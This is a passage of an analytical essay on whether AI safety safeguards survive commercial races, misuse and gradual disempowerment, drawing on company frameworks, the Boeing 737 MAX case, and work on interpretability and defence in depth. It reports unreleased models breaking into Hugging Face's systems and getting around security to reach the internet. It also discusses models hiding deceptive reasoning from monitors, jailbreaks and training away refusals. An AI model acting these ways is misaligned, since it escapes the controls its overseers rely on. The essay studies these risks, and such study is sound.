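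GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the February rewrite, found that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, the rewrite, which was a response to competition, would have made that competition worse.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, permitted the release only of models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on three areas of dangerous capability. In announcing it, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that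 it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision for adjusting requirements, and of a change that made tests for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary.

In 2026 OpenAI tightened its safeguards after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites this incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimated that its new monitoring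 required about 20% extra computing. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and said the model required stronger safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, though OpenAI was still working on such rules.

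The record doesn't show companies simply dropping safeguards under pressure. Anthropic gave up a promise to halt regardless of what its rivals did, but it kept its protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons and plans to maintain or improve them. OpenAI took on a large new burden in the middle of a race. Neither company will promise in advance to bear any burden alone, which is a serious gap if a long halt turns out to be the safeguard that matters.

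There is less evidence that careful companies lose ground. Anthropic has long presented itself as the cautious developer, and in November 2026 it completed the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days after its market debut it announced a delay in training its next model, and its shares closed up 15.9% that day, ABC News reported. One day's trading cannot establish that investors reward caution. Whether Anthropic is careful is also disputed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If the coalition is right, Anthropic may have got ahead by being less careful than it claims.

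### The Boeing 737 MAX

AI companies wrote these frameworks for themselves. Boeing needed a government certificate before it could sell the 737 MAX, but commercial pressure still led to the approval of a dangerous design. The fullest official account is the September 2020 final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

In 2011 Boeing was about to lose a major order from American Airlines to Airbus, which was offering a more fuel-efficient aircraft. Boeing fitted larger engines to its existing 737 because designing a new aircraft would have taken years longer. The new engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without any command from the pilot.

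Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without new simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training, so it had a strong reason to downplay MCAS. The committee found that in 2013 Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an older system, to avoid closer scrutiny. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who decided on pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in that role reported undue pressure.

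A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. Indonesian investigators found that a miscalibrated sensor had caused the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, to force the nose down repeatedly. After the crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a repair the fleet might have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

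The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. According to its November 2020 review, MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree, and pilots can always overpower it. The FAA also required simulator training. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The act also gives the FAA a say in which company employees do certification work on its behalf, and bars managers from interfering with them. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

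The Boeing case is good evidence that competition can defeat a safeguard that still looks intact from outside, but it gives little reason to think certification is worthless. Certification failed mainly because Boeing withheld information and its employees were checking their own company's work, and Congress could legislate against both. But it did so only after two crashes, and repairs like these would come too late if the first serious AI failure left no chance to recover.

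### Which safeguards survive competition

The main reply to the competitive argument is that companies have no reason to drop a safeguard that costs them little or makes them money. The race model supports this. If research halves the speed a team must give up for a given level of safety, the effect in the equations is the same as doubling μ. With two teams at full enmity, each knowing only its own capability, the risk falls from 67% to 33%. With five teams, it falls from 83% to 67%. The risk falls even though the teams are as hostile as before and still race as hard as they can. This directly counters the claim that technical safety work is pointless in a race, at least where the work reduces how much speed teams must give up for safety.

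Some safeguards help a company commercially. RLHF, the usual example, makes a chatbot more useful to customers, and protecting a model from theft also protects the company's investment. Other safeguards help with recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits do so. He calls this a "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own recollection, and he has an interest in defending his company, but the mechanism is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce and can see what a company does. He grants that a commercial race to the bottom is also very real.

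Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at comparable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. Research can bring more safeguards under that promise by making them less costly to copy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as all of its outside bounty hunters combined. If other companies can copy the method, they can test their own filters without recruiting hundreds of people.

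The 737 MAX shows why counting only the direct cost of a safeguard can be misleading. The aircraft already had two sensors, so comparing their readings didn't require adding another. Letting regulators and airlines understand what MCAS could do was the expensive part, because it might have led to simulator training. Similarly, an AI evaluation can be cheap to run but cost a company a great deal if the result obliges it to postpone a release.

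The reply does not cover safeguards that consist of slowing down. Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research will continue. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes Amodei as expecting that research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security measures to reach the internet, and that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own.

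## The view that misuse and social change defeat aligned systems

The delays that Amodei proposes would give developers more time to make their systems do what they intend. Some people in the field expect a disaster even if the developers succeed. A system that does exactly what its user wants will also help a user who wants to kill people or seize a government. Even without such users, companies and governments could hand work to obedient systems for ordinary reasons until they no longer needed most people, who would then lose the influence that being needed gave them. Few of the people who make these arguments conclude that alignment work is pointless.

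The arguments about misuse mostly concern intent-aligned systems, which try to do what their operators want. A value-aligned system instead acts on values meant to be good for people in general. It would refuse an operator who ordered a massacre, but it would also be hard to correct if its developers had chosen the values badly. Today's commercial models fall between the two, since developers train them to follow instructions and also to refuse some requests.

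### Obedient systems in many hands

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) starts by assuming that researchers learn to make AGI follow orders. Herd works on alignment and thinks this is achievable, but wanted to understand the consequences before helping further.

Herd expects the people in charge of AI projects to choose obedience over value alignment because they like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's. Obedience is also probably easier to achieve and leaves more room to fix mistakes.

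The owners of the first AGI could then use it to stop anyone else from building one, which writers on AI risk call a pivotal act. Herd doubts that they would. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI will not be able to do anything as neat as melting the world's AI chips with tiny machines. Its owners would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor everyone who might start a new one. They might not dare to try, and the attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war.

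So AGIs spread and soon become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which a system makes itself more intelligent and so gets better at making further improvements. Eventually an owner tells an AGI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, and keep improving until it has a weapon that will beat everyone else's. Herd compares the owners' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by attacking whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. The owners play only once, their number keeps growing, and whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd later added that the first to attack will tend to be the worst of the owners, because decent people hesitate to order mass destruction.

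Commenters disputed two of the steps. One pointed out that if the first attacker wins, an attack must be able to stop all rivals, so a pivotal act cannot be so hard. Herd replied that the act could succeed and still be bloody, which is why better people would put it off. Another commenter argued that defenders can build self-copying factories too, and that the many owners who want peace would start with far more resources than one attacker. Herd still thought attack was physically easier than defence, because releasing a lot of energy is easier than withstanding it, but conceded that the balance is unknown. This is a large concession because the scenario depends on attack having the advantage.

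Herd also revised the conclusion, since the danger now seemed so obvious that the first group to control an AGI would probably try to stop the others, even at some risk. Herd thought people could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, with a handful of superhuman systems under a few governments, and saw no workable solution in the comments. Herd still hoped that leaders who had talked to a superhuman AGI would declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AGI to enforce it, and share the benefits, which would give them time to work out value alignment.

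Premise 2, that the safeguard does no good if the larger failure happens, doesn't apply to the revised version, because the larger failure doesn't happen there. The leaders can enforce their moratorium only with a system that reliably follows orders, so the only good outcome Herd identifies depends on alignment. The original version is more damaging to the case for alignment, because alignment holds until the day of the attack but saves nobody.

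Even in the original version, limiting the number of owners can matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attack within ten years is 63% with ten owners and about 40% with five. With a hundred owners it is above 99.9%, and cutting the number to fifty lowers it only to 99.3%. Limiting access therefore reduces the ten-year risk substantially when there are few owners, but only slightly when there are many. Even then, the cut from a hundred owners to fifty lowers the risk in the first year from 63% to about 40%.

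### Alignment to whom?

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) takes as one of its starting points a more general argument that the philosopher Simon Friederich made in 2023. Friederich argues that a fully aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want. A small group with a monopoly on such a system might therefore have far more power than any present technology gives anyone. A dictator could use it to watch the whole population and defeat every foreign army. Laws about who may use the system would help only as long as other people could enforce them, since the system would still try to do what its operator wanted.

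Friederich also thinks that obedient AGI stays dangerous for as long as it exists, because power may corrupt a benevolent operator or someone worse may take over. The risk from misaligned AGI, by contrast, should fall sharply once people know how to build aligned AGI. Friederich suggests that democracies should aim instead for AGI that is not tied to any particular person's wishes.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept the danger, but they don't think it follows from the definition of alignment. A system is always aligned to some group. One that serves only its designers ignores everyone else's interests, and the designers could use it to subjugate other people, but a system could instead serve everyone whose interests matter morally. Whether alignment makes misuse more likely therefore depends on the methods developers actually use.

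People who hold this view think that RLHF probably makes misuse more likely, as does constitutional AI, a variation in which a language model supplies the feedback in place of human raters. Both methods train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to terrorists as well as to chemists, and the harmlessness training that should make up for this is easy to get around. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests its developers trained it to refuse. A small amount of further training can also remove refusals. The 2022 paper "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

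Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have the same worry about representation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal activity. Researchers can use it to make a model more honest, but anyone with the same access can use it to make the model less honest.

Other methods need not have this effect. Robustness research is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Since it does not give anyone a new way to redirect the model, the authors see no similarly direct path from it to a misuse catastrophe. They also favour control methods and alignment to a broad group. They are most confident about governance. Easing competition between developers, requiring outside risk assessments, and making cloud companies check who is renting their computers should reduce the danger from both bad users and bad systems.

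Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish between alignment methods failing to prevent misuse and causing it, and their evidence, which runs to the middle of 2025, supports the first claim better than the second. The studies they cite on biological weapons compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. To find out what RLHF adds, researchers would have to compare a model trained to be helpful with a version of the same model that only predicts text. The text-predicting version would plausibly be much less useful to an attacker, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue for this without measuring it. They call their conclusion speculative and say that alignment may be worth pursuing even if it always increases misuse risk.

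They also describe a conflict between resisting misuse and accepting correction, which better training may not remove. An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, because it would be smarter than the people trying to misuse it. But many safety researchers want systems that people can correct, and a system that accepts correction from its rightful operators may also accept it from people who steal it.

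### Does alignment make things worse overall?

*Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (Yum 2024) goes further than Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. It criticizes Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's proposal to build AI systems as "language agents", in which a language model does the reasoning and the system stores its goals and plans as ordinary sentences. People could then state a goal in plain English and read the agent's plans. Yum grants that this would make alignment easier, but argues that making it easier to give a system any goal also helps people who want to give it a terrible one, and criminals, terrorists and hostile governments all have reasons to try. Yum concludes that language agents would probably do more harm than good.

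Yum supports this with a table of good and bad uses, from cancer detection to new bioweapons, and gives three reasons to expect the bad ones to outweigh the good. Some harms are irreversible, but no benefit guarantees survival or prosperity forever. Criminals don't have to wait for regulators, as hospitals and schools do. Doing damage is also generally easier than keeping something good working. Yum borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Civilisation might not have survived, whatever the benefits of nuclear technology, and Yum thinks easy alignment could put the world in a similar position.

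Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that Yum has compared the wrong things. An alignment method is good for safety if a safe outcome is more likely with it than without it. Most of the items in Yum's table will exist either way, because surveillance and cancer detection rely on advances in computer vision and language models that do not require alignment. The comparison should count only the difference that alignment makes to each item. Yum's table also omits a catastrophe in which people lose control of an AI, which is the main thing that language agents were supposed to prevent.

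A hypothetical example shows why the omission matters. Suppose that without an alignment method there is a 20% chance of losing control of AI and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance of catastrophic misuse. The chance of a safe outcome is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If the method halves the first risk and doubles the second, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Misuse risk would have to more than triple, to above 15.6%, before the method did net harm. If the initial chance of losing control were 2% instead, the same method would lower the chance of a safe outcome from about 93% to 89%.

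The argument therefore depends largely on how dangerous misaligned systems are. Yum thinks their failures are often harmless, and gives examples such as a program that was meant to write Christmas carols but produced nonsense. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a loss of control are thinking of advanced systems that competently pursue something their developers did not intend, and that bad carols are little evidence about such systems. I think this reply shows that Yum has not established that alignment is bad for safety overall, though it does not show that alignment is good overall. Yum's closing advice is milder than the argument before it. Yum says it would be "too rash" to abandon language agents altogether, and that people need separate tools for bad users and for bad systems.

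### Safeguards that act on misuse

Several such tools already exist. Refusal training makes a model turn down dangerous requests. Limits on access keep people from using a powerful model or from changing it. Companies can use tests for dangerous abilities to learn which models need stronger protection, though the tests don't stop anybody themselves.

How well refusal training works depends on how much access people have to the model. Someone with an ordinary account has to find a jailbreak. A customer allowed to train the model further may be able to train the refusals away. Someone with the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, can do that and also alter its internal activity directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore consider the public release of weights the form of deployment most open to catastrophic misuse, although they grant that it helps independent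 safety researchers and counteracts concentration of power. In the discussion of Herd's post, one commenter concluded that a built-in conscience could withstand bad actors only if they had no access to the software or hardware. Another hoped that research on tamper-resistant models would make open release safer.

Yum doubts that either safeguard will hold, because hackers steal code, insiders already have access, and people with bad intentions can pretend to have good ones until a company trusts them. These are good reasons not to rely on either safeguard forever, but they do not show that the safeguards have no effect in the meantime. Yum does not claim that current measures are completely ineffective.

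Repeated testing can help, as the case of biological weapons shows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies in which access to a language model made no significant difference to the quality of people's plans for an attack. By 2025, reports from Anthropic and OpenAI contained evidence that newer models were becoming more useful for such work, a change that a company relying on a single earlier test would have missed.

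Premise 2 is weak for all these measures, because attackers differ. A refusal that a government's hackers can defeat may still stop a lone amateur, and a restriction that fails after three years has still prevented misuse during that time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that misuse depends on people's motives, their other resources and who is watching them, so there are many places to intervene. A sudden takeover by a system already stronger than everyone would leave far fewer. The premise is closest to true where a single success would destroy everything and a great many capable people keep trying. It also holds for refusal training when the attacker is the company that built the model, or a government that controls it, since either can train the refusals out.

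### Losing influence without an attacker

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a disaster in which no AI rebels and nobody sets out to misuse one. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. They think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

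People have money to spend mainly because employers need their labour. The paper puts wages at about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and people have less influence over what companies produce. A firm that requires human oversight of every decision becomes slower than its rivals. People might still grow richer for a time, through shares or government payments, while losing their say over where resources go. In the worse case, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

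States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxing the public and can be less responsive to it. Even these governments need people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders. A state with automated security forces would not depend on their obedience. Harmful ideologies have also been limited by their dependence on people, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on by themselves could spread without keeping any human community alive.

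Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another would only shift the problem between them. Suppose the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income. Citizens who once funded the state through their taxes would now depend on it for money, so they would have less power over it at the same time that it needed them less. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation would use their wealth to influence the rules.

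Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems is not sufficient. Suppose a company tells its AI to cut costs, and the AI replaces the staff. Competitors do the same to avoid bankruptcy, and a government short of revenue welcomes the profits. Every system has done what its owner asked, so none has a fault that better alignment would correct, even if nobody would have chosen the outcome.

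One objection is that everyone could have their own aligned AI to look after their interests. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors answered that even fully aligned representatives might not solve the problem of getting people to act together. The author was not certain, and said the answer depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter at once. In an arms race between small states, for example, AI diplomats might negotiate a settlement or find cleverer ways to threaten one another.

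*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more sceptical. Its author guesses that such scenarios are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The post also disputes that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and an aligned system might govern better and even give them more effective control. If that is right, whether the loss of human decision-making is a disaster depends on how well AI is aligned. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind also assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Anyone who forecasts decades of social upheaval should explain why it would not interrupt the companies and supply chains that AI depends on.

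Kulveit and colleagues rely on historical parallels and reasoning about incentives, which make the danger credible but do not establish how likely it is. Their argument also does not show that alignment is useless. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as a "Phase 2" problem, which people will face only if they have first solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse. On that view, alignment has no value only if people are certain to fail in Phase 2.

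Refusal training helps much less here than against terrorists, because nobody is asking for anything forbidden. Tests could help if they covered different abilities, and Kulveit and colleagues want developers to measure how well models influence people's emotions, write persuasively and invent ideologies. They expect legal limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps, because the limits cost money and will give an advantage to countries that ignore them, but they think stopgaps may be important steps towards something better. They also suggest building AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with an automated economy. This proposal can work only if the delegates are aligned with the people they represent.

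## The view that imperfect safeguards add up

Many people who work on AI safety regard their own methods as imperfect but worth having, as Kulveit and colleagues regard legal limits. They accept that each method sometimes fails and that none is enough alone, but they expect several together to lower the risk substantially. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, meaning that harm can occur only if all the protections fail.

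### Interpretability as one layer

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei hoped for much more than this from a single method. He described a check-up that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of fault in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would examine a model, train it further to correct the faults and examine it again, much as doctors scan a patient before and after treatment. He bet strongly that the field would develop such a check-up within five to ten years, but worried that this might be too slow because extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

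As part of his evidence, he noted that researchers had found over 30 million features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had found perhaps 3%. He also described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes, and other teams looked for it. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. A planted fault is easier to find than the aims of a model that is trying to hide them, but the exercise showed that the tools could help with a diagnosis.

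Neel Nanda, who then led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded to Amodei's essay that year. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even that it was the only one. He had reasoned that a deceptive AI can tell its examiners whatever they want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. He now gave up both beliefs. He thought that people who argued this way held tests of behaviour to a strict standard but forgot to hold interpretability to the same one.

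His main difficulty was proving a negative. Researchers learn something important if they find a model reasoning about how to deceive them, but if they find nothing, they may have missed it, because the tools make errors and nobody has the correct answers to check them against. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them. In the discussion that followed, one commenter proposed running only the part of a model that researchers understood, once that part reached 99.9%, and leaving out the rest, where deception could go undetected. Another replied that existing explanations covered perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they addressed.

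Nanda loosely defined high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he did not expect any current line of research to reach it for superintelligence. He still wanted people to work on interpretability. A probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, takes so little computation that a company can run it all the time. When the probe raises an alarm, the company can run a slower check that takes more computation, such as having a second model read the first one's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Interpretability might also help researchers stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. And if a model did something strange, such as apparently planting a weakness in critical software, researchers could use the tools to find possible explanations and then check them by other means. Interpretability is useful here if it catches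 some of what other methods miss, even if it is no more accurate than they are.

Nanda's set of defences is less ambitious than Amodei's scan. A reliable scan could give a company good grounds to release a model. Nanda's defences can give it good grounds to stop, but a clean result from them is only weak evidence that the model is safe. The two men are closer on whether partial progress counts. Amodei wrote that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems.

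The evidence from 2026 fits Nanda's view better so far. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research published before December 2025 and found that methods for reading a model's internals were not yet common, and that nobody had shown them to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model. Experts still disagreed about how much these methods could achieve.

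Nanda thought that reading the chain of thought was probably a better first choice than interpretability for early powerful systems. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, has since found that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening (announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research behind that announcement, that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated. This supports Nanda's advice not to depend on one method, but it also means that a set of defences can get worse even if nobody removes any of them.

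### The Swiss cheese model

The usual picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. He compared an organisation's protections to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that in hospitals the holes open and close at random, and a patient comes to harm when holes in all the slices happen to line up.

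*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes the two kinds of holes in Reason's model. Active failures are errors or violations by front-line workers. Latent failures lie further back, in poor management decisions or flawed designs, and can go unnoticed for years. MCAS's reliance on one sensor at a time was a latent failure in the 737 MAX. The model encouraged investigators to look past the last person who made a mistake. It became so popular that six speakers in a row showed Swiss cheese diagrams at one conference, as the safety expert Ronald Westrum told a US government committee in 2000.

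The Swiss cheese model explains how accidents happen, but it doesn't measure how much protection an extra slice gives. It also describes holes that line up by chance, whereas a person attacking an AI system searches for them.

Bengio and colleagues use a Swiss cheese diagram for AI safeguards and compare the approach with the control of infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they can reduce infections substantially. A language model's developer might train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and what the model returns, and monitor what gets through. Other safeguards lie outside the company. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, and controls on their sale could stop the attack.

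The survey also covers the weaknesses of these safeguards. Filters take extra computing power and are vulnerable to some attacks. People who oversee an AI tend to trust it too much and often cannot keep up with it. Developers can stop an AI agent from acting on the outside world, but then it can't do jobs that require such action. Bengio and colleagues also say that defence in depth may be less effective against systemic risks, which come from AI's spread through the economy and society. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear is one such risk, and it involves no single dangerous event that a barrier could stop.

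Companies have written the same idea into their safety plans. Twelve published or updated such plans in 2025, and several plans mention defence in depth by name. Under most of them, the company adds more layers depending on test results. If a model could give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, for example, the company promises tighter security, limits on how it offers the model to users, and closer monitoring. The plan from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has four levels. Level 2 requires real-time monitoring, filters on users' prompts, detection of unusual behaviour and access controls, and level 3 adds a phased release and access rules that involve more than one party. In 2025 several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues still call the effectiveness of these plans uncertain,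 partly because outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose plan for truthful AI Soares criticised, had already helped work out some simple mathematics of layered defences. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers that a danger must get through before it kills everyone. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe for humanity to recover. For a virus released by terrorists, prevention might mean restricting access to dangerous information, response might mean early detection and containment, and resilience might mean self-sufficient shelters.

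They write the probability of extinction from a given danger as

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%. Then p is 1%, and halving any one of the three brings it down to 0.5%. Equal cuts in percentage points have unequal effects, however. Taking ten points off c halves the total risk, but taking ten points off g lowers it only to 0.8%.

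Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which of the three probabilities the available money can halve the most times. A probability close to 100% is usually a bad choice. For example, a catastrophe caused by a large asteroid would almost certainly be global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on the response and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, the cheapest improvements to each eventually run out, so a large enough budget should be split among all three.

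The formula holds even if the weaknesses of the layers are related, because g and e are conditional probabilities, measured only in cases where the earlier layers have already failed. The advice about halving also assumes that work on one layer doesn't change the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge leaving out such interactions. For example, restrictions on movement during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

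In the model, prevention becomes more valuable when a later stage offers no protection, which is a strong answer to one form of the dominance argument. If nobody could survive a global catastrophe caused by AI, e would be 100%. With c and g as before, the risk of extinction would be 10%, and halving c would remove five percentage points of risk instead of half a point.

But the formula applies to one danger that passes through successive stages, and many dominance arguments are about a different danger that bypasses the safeguard entirely. In Yudkowsky's example of DeepMind and Facebook, the total risk includes a risk from Facebook that DeepMind's work does not reduce, so halving DeepMind's own risk does not halve the total.

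### Four claims that people run together

People who say that safeguards "add up" can mean four different things, and each depends on its own assumption.

People who hold this view may mean that layers multiply protection. If three checks each miss one dangerous action in ten, and each works as well on the actions the others missed as on the rest, only one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. Some measurements support the general idea that extra layers make misuse harder. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that experts needed about 40 times as long to defeat the protections against biological misuse on one leading model as on another released six months earlier, though they eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* attributes the rise to companies' investment in added protections rather than to the models' greater ability.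 This increase should discourage many amateurs, but it does not show how much the chance of a successful attack fell.

A different claim is that partial methods catch failures early, in systems too weak to do much damage. Nanda relied on this claim when he wrote that interpretability would be worthwhile even if it helped only with powerful systems short of superintelligence. A single test can be useful in this way with no other safeguard behind it. The claim depends on dangerous tendencies appearing first in weaker systems, in a form people can recognise, and on somebody acting on the warning. Soares rejects the first condition in his sharp left turn argument. OceanGate's neglect of its hull readings shows how the second can fail.

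Safeguards may also give people more time. Amodei wanted democratic countries to use controls on chip exports to keep a lead of a year or two over China, and then to use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He thought this could decide whether his scan worked in time. Delay helps only if people use it to make the next stage safer, and if that work advances faster than the danger grows. If companies used the extra year to make their models more capable while interpretability advanced at its old pace, the gap between the two, which worried Amodei, would grow.

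Finally, a safeguard can help in futures where the larger failure never happens. If governments slow the race, or the sharp left turn doesn't occur, a tool for catching deceptive models would still prevent accidents. This argument holds only if such futures are reasonably likely and the safeguard would make a difference in them. A tool adds little if companies would have fixed the same fault anyway to keep their customers.

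An objection to one of these claims often doesn't affect the others. If Soares is right about the jump, combining today's methods won't contain the strongest systems, and people may learn little from early failures about later ones. But the time before the jump could still be valuable, as Cotton-Barratt argued in his reply to Soares. Similarly, evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others. The AISI result is about human experts attacking current models, so it isn't evidence about whether a weak AI will reveal the aims of a strong one.

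### Much more capable systems

Most people who recommend layered safeguards concede that these may not hold against AI far more capable than today's. Nanda was pessimistic about every method of reliably safeguarding a superintelligence, because people can hardly work out how something much smarter than them would evade their plans. He saw three options: people could decide not to build it, rely on research by less powerful AIs to find better methods, or go ahead with unreliable safeguards and "roll the dice".

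Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI. When the panel published its first findings in July 2026, he said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In September, he told the UN Security Council that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

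Cotton-Barratt and colleagues identify one reason why layers of defence might fail here. An agent that wants to kill everyone can anticipate people's plans for survival and respond to them, whereas most disasters do not adapt to defences. Their examples include an AI that learns rapidly and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives.

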